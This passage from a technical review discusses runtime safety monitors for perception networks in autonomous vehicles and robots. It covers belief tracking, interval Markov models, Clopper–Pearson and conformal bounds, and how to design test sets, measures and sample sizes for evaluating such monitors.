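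Their alternative stores the outputs instead of the beliefs. It makes one copy of the model for each output received so far, sends every path that contradicts an output back to the start, and uses a model checker to find the highest probability of reaching a crash. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of outputs, but memory use grows with every new output.

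Junges and colleagues tested both methods on sequences of up to 500 outputs, with a limit of one second per output. In two airport models whose sensor switches between two states, which is one way to represent persistent errors, belief tracking didn't reach 100 outputs in any of 50 sequences, while the alternative reached 100 in all of them. With its faster solver, the alternative also completed all 500 outputs, taking less than a second in total on average. Belief tracking did well on a robot model with 377,101 states but completed only one sequence in 50 on another with 2,161. Its performance depends more on how many states remain possible after the outputs than on the size of the model.

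### Looking up the risk while driving

A vehicle may not have time to run a model checker between frames. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) run it in advance to calculate the lowest probability of staying safe for each state and control action, and store the results in a table. During operation, the monitor only has to look up the entries and average them, weighted by its belief.

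They tested this on two simulated water tanks that drain constantly and share one supply, which can fill only one tank at a time. Neither tank may run dry or overflow in the next ten steps. The sensors are noisy and sometimes report "empty" or "full" whatever the true level is. Filling the table for 51,005 starting states took about 24 hours on a server with 80 processors.

In 74 of 500 test runs, a tank ran dry or overflowed. The table compares a monitor that used the mean of the belief, one that used the full belief and one that was given the true state. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability of safety and the observed share of safe outcomes. The last column shows the chance that the monitor rates a safe moment as safer than an unsafe one.

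| Monitor uses | Calibration error | Part due to overconfidence | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the belief | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.828 |
| Full belief | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.870 |

The full belief distinguished safe moments from unsafe ones clearly better than its mean did, and almost as well as the true state. But the false "empty" and "full" readings occurred at random with a constant probability, so the test doesn't show what happens when an error persists.

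Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that the monitor never overstates safety on average, under three assumptions. The model must not overstate safety, the belief must be calibrated, and, given the true state, the monitor's estimate must contain no further information about whether the system stays safe. Persistent errors break the second assumption, because a state assigned a probability of 0.2% may really have a probability of 12.5%. They may also break the third, since a monitor that is wrong now is likely to be wrong in the next few steps. To explain the good result in the table, Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the belief may contain information about how well the state estimator will perform in the near future. If so, the third assumption doesn't hold even for the tanks.

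The calibration assumption is also slightly too weak for the proof. It only requires each state's probability, taken separately, to match the observed frequency. The proof requires the whole belief to be right on average whenever the monitor reports a particular risk, which doesn't follow from that assumption when there are three or more states with different risks. A builder should therefore check the final risk figure against observed outcomes as well as checking the belief.

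### Learning the model from recorded runs

These monitors need a model that gives probabilities for how the system moves and how its sensors err. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn these probabilities from simulated runs. Their model gives each transition a range of probabilities, which starts wide and narrows as data accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these ranges. It uses the same copying method as the 2021 work, so its computing time is also polynomial.

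To reduce the data it needs, the learning procedure also computes the lowest possible risk for a sample of output sequences. When the gap between a sequence's lowest and highest possible risk is wide, the procedure collects more runs like it. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states.

Skurka and colleagues compared the result with an ideal monitor that knew the true model. In a test with two robots that might collide, a learned model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the version with ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was largest when dangerous states were rare in the data, because a few unrepresentative samples could make a high risk look low. Two monitors that learned from outputs without a model were less accurate. One used regression, and the other used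 a form of conformal prediction designed for systems without random behaviour.

The extra caution takes more computing time. In one of the robot tests, a risk estimate took 20 ms, compared with 1.8 ms for single probabilities. That is fast enough for ten frames a second, but the model had only 2,161 states. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and learning for a model twice that size didn't finish within 12 hours.

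The proof that this monitor is cautious applies only when the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. The ranges approach the true values as data accumulate, but they have no stated confidence level for a limited number of runs. The proof of convergence also fails if the model leaves out a relevant variable, which on the road could be whether the person's coat matches the wall. When Skurka and colleagues hid some variables from the learner in a simple board game, even the monitor with ranges underestimated some risks.

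### Where confidence intervals fit

A standard statistical method can give such ranges a confidence level. The confidence interval should apply to the probability that the network reports 20 m when a person is at 8 m, rather than to the distance itself. This works regardless of how many peaks the estimates have.

The calculation starts from counts. If an output occurs k times in N independent frames of the same true state, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability runs from

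lower = B(a/2; k, N − k + 1) to upper = B(1 − a/2; k + 1, N − k)

where a is the permitted error, such as 0.05, and B(q; u, v) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters u and v has probability q. When k is zero the lower end is 0, and when k equals N the upper end is 1. This interval is exact in the sense that its coverage never falls below the stated level, even for small samples. For 40 misses in 100 frames with a person, the 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.50. For an output that never occurred in 100 frames, it runs from 0 to 0.036.

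An interval Markov decision process uses these ranges in place of single transition probabilities. Each of its states combines a true state with an estimate of it. The controller's action depends on the estimate and changes the true state, and the ranges bound the probability of each possible next estimate. A model checker then looks for the probabilities within the ranges, and the outcomes of any choices the model leaves open, that make the system least safe.

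Cleaveland and colleagues used this method in their 2025 study of automatic braking, which used the YOLO11 object detector and a simulated red car as the obstacle. They divided the distance into bins and counted detections in each. To be 95% confident that the intervals held in all bins at once, they divided the permitted error of 5% by the number of bins. With 42 bins, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.9%.

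The detector may also work better at the near end of a 5 m bin than at the far end, and a single detection rate for the bin hides this difference. So they fitted a smooth curve to the detection rate over the whole range and widened each bin's interval by the amount the curve changes within that bin. The guarantee depends on the assumption that this widening covers the true change, which they left for later work to examine.

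The counts came from 181,000 frames in 500 runs. In 500 further runs, the car started 50 m away at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a collision. The range calculated from the model agreed with this interval for every bin width tested. Without the widening step, it agreed only for small bins, and the range from an earlier method that used the raw detection rates did not agree for any bin width.

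Consecutive frames of one run are not independent, though. At 5 m per bin, each run contributes about nine frames to a bin. If these always agreed, the correct intervals would be about three times as wide. The model also draws each detection result independently. If a detector finds an obstacle in half of all frames, the model puts the chance of ten misses in a row at about 0.1%, but the true chance could be as high as 50%. Wider intervals on the rate per frame don't correct this. The independence assumption did no visible harm in these tests, but they all used the same obstacle.

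Peper and colleagues apply the approach to a simulated car that has to build up momentum between two hills and uses a network to estimate its position from pictures. They sort the estimation errors into 11 classes and compute an interval for each class in each state, so the model can represent error distributions with several peaks. They can then guarantee, with a stated confidence in the data, that the probability of a run meeting the requirement is at least a stated value.

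Two details of the printed algorithm weaken this guarantee. It computes intervals only for errors that occurred in the data, although an error that never occurred in 100 frames could still have a probability of 3.6%. The model could therefore omit a rare second peak. The algorithm also divides the permitted error among the 11 classes but not among the roughly 1,000 states. At 95% confidence per state, up to about 50 states could have an interval that misses the true value.

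The study also checks whether the model still applies in a new environment. For each state, it uses new labelled data to calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old intervals. The paper reports that the median of these results over all states was enough to tell familiar environments from changed ones. The median can stay high even if the model is badly wrong in a few states, so anyone building a monitor should look at the states near a hazard individually.

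### Using the intervals in a monitor

Both 2025 studies verify a system before it operates, and neither provides a runtime monitor. But a builder can run the model checker from every state and store the worst-case risks in a table, as in the water-tank study. The monitor can also make its belief more cautious by using the upper end of the interval for a hazard and the lower end for the safe answer at each update.

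Suppose the estimator reported the far distance in 40 of 100 frames with a person and in all 100 frames with a wall. The 95% intervals for these two rates are 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.96 to 1. If the probability of a person starts at 0.3 and the frames are independent, five reports of the far distance reduce it to 0.4% when the monitor uses the raw rates, or 1.6% when it uses the cautious ends of the intervals, 0.50 and 0.96. A monitor that brakes when the probability exceeds 1% would therefore brake only if it used the cautious rates. Even 1.6% is too low if the five frames repeat one mistake, and the intervals are too narrow unless the 100 frames with a person come from 100 separate encounters.

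## When one interval is enough, and how to test a monitor that uses several

Tracking several modes requires a more complicated network, more calibration data and, usually, a belief state that the monitor updates with every frame. A single interval needs none of this, and for many systems it is the better choice.

### What a single interval does well

A conformal interval reaches its stated coverage on average, whatever the shape of the errors. For 95% coverage it needs only 19 calibration cases, while separately calibrating a mode that contains 3% of cases takes about 630. To compute the interval in each new frame, the monitor only has to add one number to the estimate and subtract the same number from it.

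A single interval also doesn't require a list of modes, which can be incomplete. In the city-traffic test of Aurandt and colleagues, at least one vehicle in eight ended up more than 2 m from all six of its predicted positions. An interval calibrated on the same traffic would take those errors into account.

One interval is enough when a scene has only one mode, or when all the modes lie on the same side of the safety limit, since separating them then wouldn't change the decision. For example, a vehicle that needs 12 m to stop can drive on whether the wall is at 20 m or 32 m, and an interval from 19 to 33 m is enough to show this. When Cairoli and colleagues tested GenQPM on a case where every margin was positive, its separate intervals were wider in total than the single one.

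A one-sided bound can be enough even when the modes lie on opposite sides of the limit. Let L be the distance for which

P(d < L) = a

given the image, where a is the permitted miss rate. L is below 12 m exactly when P(d < 12) is greater than a. Braking whenever L is below 12 m is therefore the same rule as braking whenever the probability of a violation exceeds a. If missing a person is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%, so the builder needs a bound with 99% coverage. When the person has a weight of 0.03, this bound is at about 7.8 m, and the vehicle brakes. A 95% bound would be at about 19 m, and the vehicle would drive on.

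If the only choice is between braking and driving on, a one-sided bound that is right for each image does as well as the full distribution. A builder who is unsure how to weigh missed hazards against false alarms can choose a higher confidence level and accept more false alarms. These matter little for a warehouse robot that loses two seconds at each stop, but they matter much more on a motorway.

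### Error bounds that depend on the state

Single intervals also fit existing verification tools. A reachability tool computes every state a system could reach, given its equations of motion and a limit on its perception error. It can use an interval such as ±0.5 m directly as that limit. But a single limit for the whole drive has to be wide enough for the places where perception error is largest, and the extra width adds up from step to step.

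Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, set a separate limit for each region of the state space:

1. Record many runs, with the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. Divide the states into M regions. A search program picks the borders so that the limits are small where the system spends most of its time and early in a run, because early errors have longer to grow.
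3. For each region, find the largest error that each run made there.
4. Apply split conformal prediction to these largest errors, with a permitted miss rate of α/M. The threshold is the region's error limit.
5. Give the limits to the reachability tool.

The chance of exceeding any limit is at most the sum of the M miss rates, which is α. With α = 0.05, the true state therefore stays inside the computed sets for the whole run with at least 95% probability. Each run counts as one example in a region, so the guarantee holds even when an error persists from frame to frame.

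The first test used the simulated car between two hills that Peper and colleagues also studied. With seven regions, the widest set of possible positions in 90 steps was 0.115 units, on a track 1.8 units long. An earlier method, whose limits vary with time instead of state, gave 0.225. A longer study from the same group, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tuned the time-based method with more data, which lowered its figure to 0.177 and reduced the improvement over it from about a half to about a third.

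The longer study added a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to drive round a corner. For each test, the table compares whichever state-based version had the smallest sets with whichever time-based version did. The target was for 95% of runs to fall within the limits.

| Result | Limits by state | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|
| Hill car: total width of the position sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
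| Hill car: runs within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Hill car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the position sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: runs within the limits | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The hill car's sets became 21% smaller but took about five times as long to compute, while the racing car's sets hardly changed. With only two regions, the hill car's sets were nearly twice as wide in total as with the time-based method.

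These results are good evidence that single intervals can support a proof about a whole system, but neither study examined errors with several peaks. If the person-or-wall scene filled one region, and the network missed the person in more runs than the region's miss rate allows, that region's limit would be about 12 m. The other regions could keep their small limits, but the tool could no longer show that the vehicle is safe in front of the pale shape.

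A runtime monitor can't use the limits in quite the same way, because the regions depend on the true state and the monitor has only an estimate. If the estimate is 20 m, using the limit for far obstacles would rule out a person at 8 m. The monitor should instead keep every possible distance whose own limit allows an estimate of 20 m. The resulting set can contain several separate intervals. This is the same construction as calibrating near and far obstacles separately.

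### Where a single bound falls short

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) use a single bound to monitor safety on traffic data in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*. They predict safety margins from images and subtract a conformal correction from each one. They calibrate the correction only on how far the network overestimates the margin, so the result is a one-sided lower bound. If the bound is positive, the monitor certifies that the vehicle has met the requirement, for example over the last five time steps.

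They tested it on 567 driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, redrawn as small overhead images, with a coverage target of 90%. The monitor met the target for every requirement. Training the network to predict the smallest margin of the whole period directly also made the bound tighter, without any list of modes. For a requirement about the space ahead over 17 time steps, this reduced the correction to 1.91, from 2.94 when the network predicted the margin at each step and the monitor combined them.

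But the coverage hid many errors in the unsafe steps. One of the safety-critical requirements held in 96% of time steps, and the version that predicted whole periods certified 85.0% of all steps as safe. It also certified 31.9% of the steps in which the requirement did not hold, but these errors made up only about 1.3% of all steps. Even if the monitor had certified every unsafe step, it would have been wrong in 4% of steps, which is within the permitted 10%.

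Hoxha and colleagues also tried a stricter guarantee, that the bound holds at every step in 90% of scenes. The monitor then certified no unsafe steps, but the share of steps it certified fell from 85.0% to 52.0%. For three safety-critical requirements combined, which held in 34% of steps, the certified share fell from 2.6% to zero, so a vehicle that needed a certificate to proceed would never move. Separate bounds for each mode would help only if a distinct mode causes the large errors, and the study didn't examine whether one does.

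The one-sided bound for the person has a similar weakness. It matches the cost rule only if it is right for each image, but conformal calibration guarantees coverage only on average across images. A bound with 99% average coverage could miss every person if fewer than one frame in a hundred contains one.

### Building the test set

The builder of a monitor that uses several modes should compare it with a one-sided bound tuned to give the same number of false alarms. The extra work helps only if the monitor misses fewer hazards than the bound does.

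The test set should consist of separate encounters that were not used for training, calibration or choosing thresholds. The builder sorts them by kind of scene and by which answer was true, using a measurement such as a laser scan rather than the network's own labels, which may not match the true modes.

Testers can stage hazards that are rare on the road, for instance by having people in pale coats (or dummies) stand in front of pale walls. This quickly measures coverage and missed hazards, provided the staged scenes look like real ones. It is useless for checking weights, because in a test set where half of the ambiguous scenes contain a person, a correct weight of 0.03 would look far too low. To check weights and false alarms, testers need encounters from ordinary driving.

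### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage in each mode | Among encounters where this mode was the true one, the share with the true value inside the set |
| Hazard modes missed | Among encounters with a hazard, the share in which no predicted mode is near the true value |
| Calibration of weights | Among encounters with a similar predicted weight for a hazard, the share that had one |
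| Set size | The total length of all the pieces, counting any overlap once |
| Missed alarms | Among encounters with a hazard, the share with no alarm before the deadline |
| False alarms | The number of alarms without a hazard per hour of driving |
| Delay | The time from the first frame that shows the hazard to the alarm |

Coverage can be high even when the network misses modes. A very wide set may contain the person although the network listed only the wall, but that set will then cause false alarms elsewhere. Average size can also be misleading when some intervals are infinite, as in GenQPM's room test. The share of frames in which the monitor permitted no action is often more informative.

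The deadline for an alarm depends on speed. For the person who comes into view at 20 m, the deadline is eight frames, so the test should count a miss if the monitor needs ten. False alarm rates per frame tend to make a monitor look better than it is. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.1% can mean 36 false alarms an hour.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) summarises a monitor's effect on the whole system in three numbers. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost when the monitor intervenes. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the harm the system would cause without the monitor.

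Suppose a monitor faces 1,000 encounters, 30 with people and 970 with walls, and each missed person counts as 100 units of harm. The monitor detects 27 of the people and brakes for 97 of the walls. Its safety gain is 2,700, its residual hazard is 300, and its availability cost is 97 unnecessary stops. It is right in 90% of encounters, while a monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 97% but has a safety gain of zero and a residual hazard of 3,000. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a perception monitor with the same three measures, criticizes accuracy, recall and precision for treating every error as equally hazardous.

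### Scores that reward correct weights

Grouping encounters by predicted weight shows whether the weights are right, but it takes a lot of data. With 1,000 encounters and a true share of 0.03, the observed share will usually fall between 0.02 and 0.04. A single score is more convenient for comparing two networks. It should come from a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets the best average score when it outputs the true probabilities.

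The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. If p is the reported weight of the person, and o is 1 if there is a person and 0 if not, the Brier score is (p − o)². The logarithmic score is −log of the weight given to the correct answer. Lower is better for both. The table shows how much a wrong weight adds to the average score when the true share is 0.03.

| Reported weight | Added to the Brier score | Added to the logarithmic score |
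|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.0009 | Infinite |

A weight that is too low by a factor of 30 gets a slightly better Brier score than one that is too high by a factor of two. The logarithmic score is much better for a monitor because it heavily penalises a network that gives a real hazard almost no weight. A builder should compute this score from the weights alone, since a score based on the full density also depends on how precisely the network locates each peak.

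Coverage, set size and the error of the best guess are unsuitable for this purpose. A network could report any weights for the person and the wall without changing its best-guess error.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of people. The chance that it misses none of n people is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So if a monitor misses none of 59 independent examples, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is under 5%. If people make up 3% of the ambiguous frames, collecting 59 examples takes about 2,000 independent frames on average, and being 95% sure of getting enough takes about 2,400.

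| Miss rate to rule out | Examples needed, with no misses | Frames to collect for a 3% mode |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 100,000 |

A good monitor can fail such a test. With a true miss rate of 1%, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 examples without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the number of examples required to 93. The builder has to choose between the two plans in advance, because starting with 59 and extending the test to 93 after a miss gives a monitor with a 5% miss rate about a 7.5% chance of passing.

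Correlated frames increase these numbers, as they do in calibration. If each encounter lasts 20 frames and the errors persist throughout, 2,000 independent examples require 40,000 frames. The simplest remedy is to count encounters instead of frames and record a miss if the monitor fails at any point before the deadline. Waite and colleagues similarly take only the largest error from each run.

### Modes that are missing from the training data

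A network can't be expected to list an answer that was absent from its training data. To test how the monitor handles such a case, a builder can remove one kind of hazard, such as cyclists, from the training and calibration data, retrain the network and test it on the removed examples. If the retrained network gives "wall" a weight of 0.99, neither the any-mode rule nor the cost rule will help, and the test shows whether any other check raises an alarm. This tests the design rather than the product, because the retrained network won't be the one used on the road.

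Other checks are necessary because any monitor that works from the network's output can miss confident errors in unfamiliar scenes, as the survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) points out. Monitors that examine the input image detect obvious anomalies well but are less reliable on subtle ones, and those that examine the network's internal activity often need a lot of computing power. The survey concludes that no single monitor can address every risk.

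In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who study runway detection for aircraft, suggest separate monitors for operating conditions outside the design, inputs unlike the training data, and signs that the network itself is wrong. In a vehicle approved only for daylight, the first would respond to darkness and the second to a kind of coat missing from the training data. Dario and colleagues also stress that unfamiliar inputs are only a rough guide to errors, because a network can succeed on an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one. The person-or-wall frame may be quite familiar, so the monitor for unfamiliar inputs might not react to it.

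Data from ordinary driving can put an upper bound on how often the true answer is missing from the network's list. If the list included the true answer in all of 2,000 separate encounters, then the true answer is missing in less than 0.15% of encounters, with 95% confidence. For a vehicle that meets 100 such scenes a day, that could still mean about one missing answer a week. The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test.

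### A changed environment

In the studies of state-dependent bounds, the network was trained on sharp hill-car images and tested on blurred ones. Both papers present this as a test of changed conditions. But the calibration images had the same blur as the test images, so the result shows that calibration can correct for a change the builder already has data on. It doesn't show what happens when blur first appears after calibration. Waite and colleagues leave the step from simulation or laboratory to deployment for future work. Hoxha and colleagues also drew their calibration and test scenes at random from the same part of the Waymo data.

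A proper test keeps the network and all thresholds fixed and changes one condition at a time, such as dusk, rain, a dirty lens or a new site. It measures coverage and missed alarms again for each mode in each condition. Five conditions with 59 examples each already require 295 encounters with a person.

Software can imitate some changes, such as fog or blur, by altering recorded images. Dario and colleagues distinguish these from changes in the scene's contents, such as new kinds of objects, which usually require new recordings. At least part of the test should also run with the monitor in control, because earlier braking can change how people and other drivers behave.

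If coverage for people falls at dusk, the builder can recalibrate with images taken at dusk or restrict the vehicle to daylight. The restriction needs a reliable check of the light level, which must also be tested.

### A checklist for a reviewer

- In which scenes did the builder look for split predictions, and which hazard modes turned up?
- How many hazards does a one-sided bound miss at the same false alarm rate?
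- Is any hazard rarer than the miss rate that the coverage target permits? If so, what protects against it?
- How many separate encounters with each hazard mode went into calibration, and how many into the test? With fewer than 59 in the test, even a perfect result can't rule out a miss rate of 5%.
- Does the report give coverage and missed alarms for each hazard mode, or only an average?
- What probability triggers an alarm, and did the builder check weights that small against real frequencies?
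- If the monitor combines frames, what evidence is there that their errors are independent?
- Does the alarm come before the braking deadline when the software runs on the vehicle's own computer?
- How often does the monitor permit no action, and what does the vehicle do then?
- When the builder left a hazard out of the training data, did any other check detect it?
- Which changes in the environment did the builder test without recalibrating, and what would lead the operator to take the vehicle off the road?
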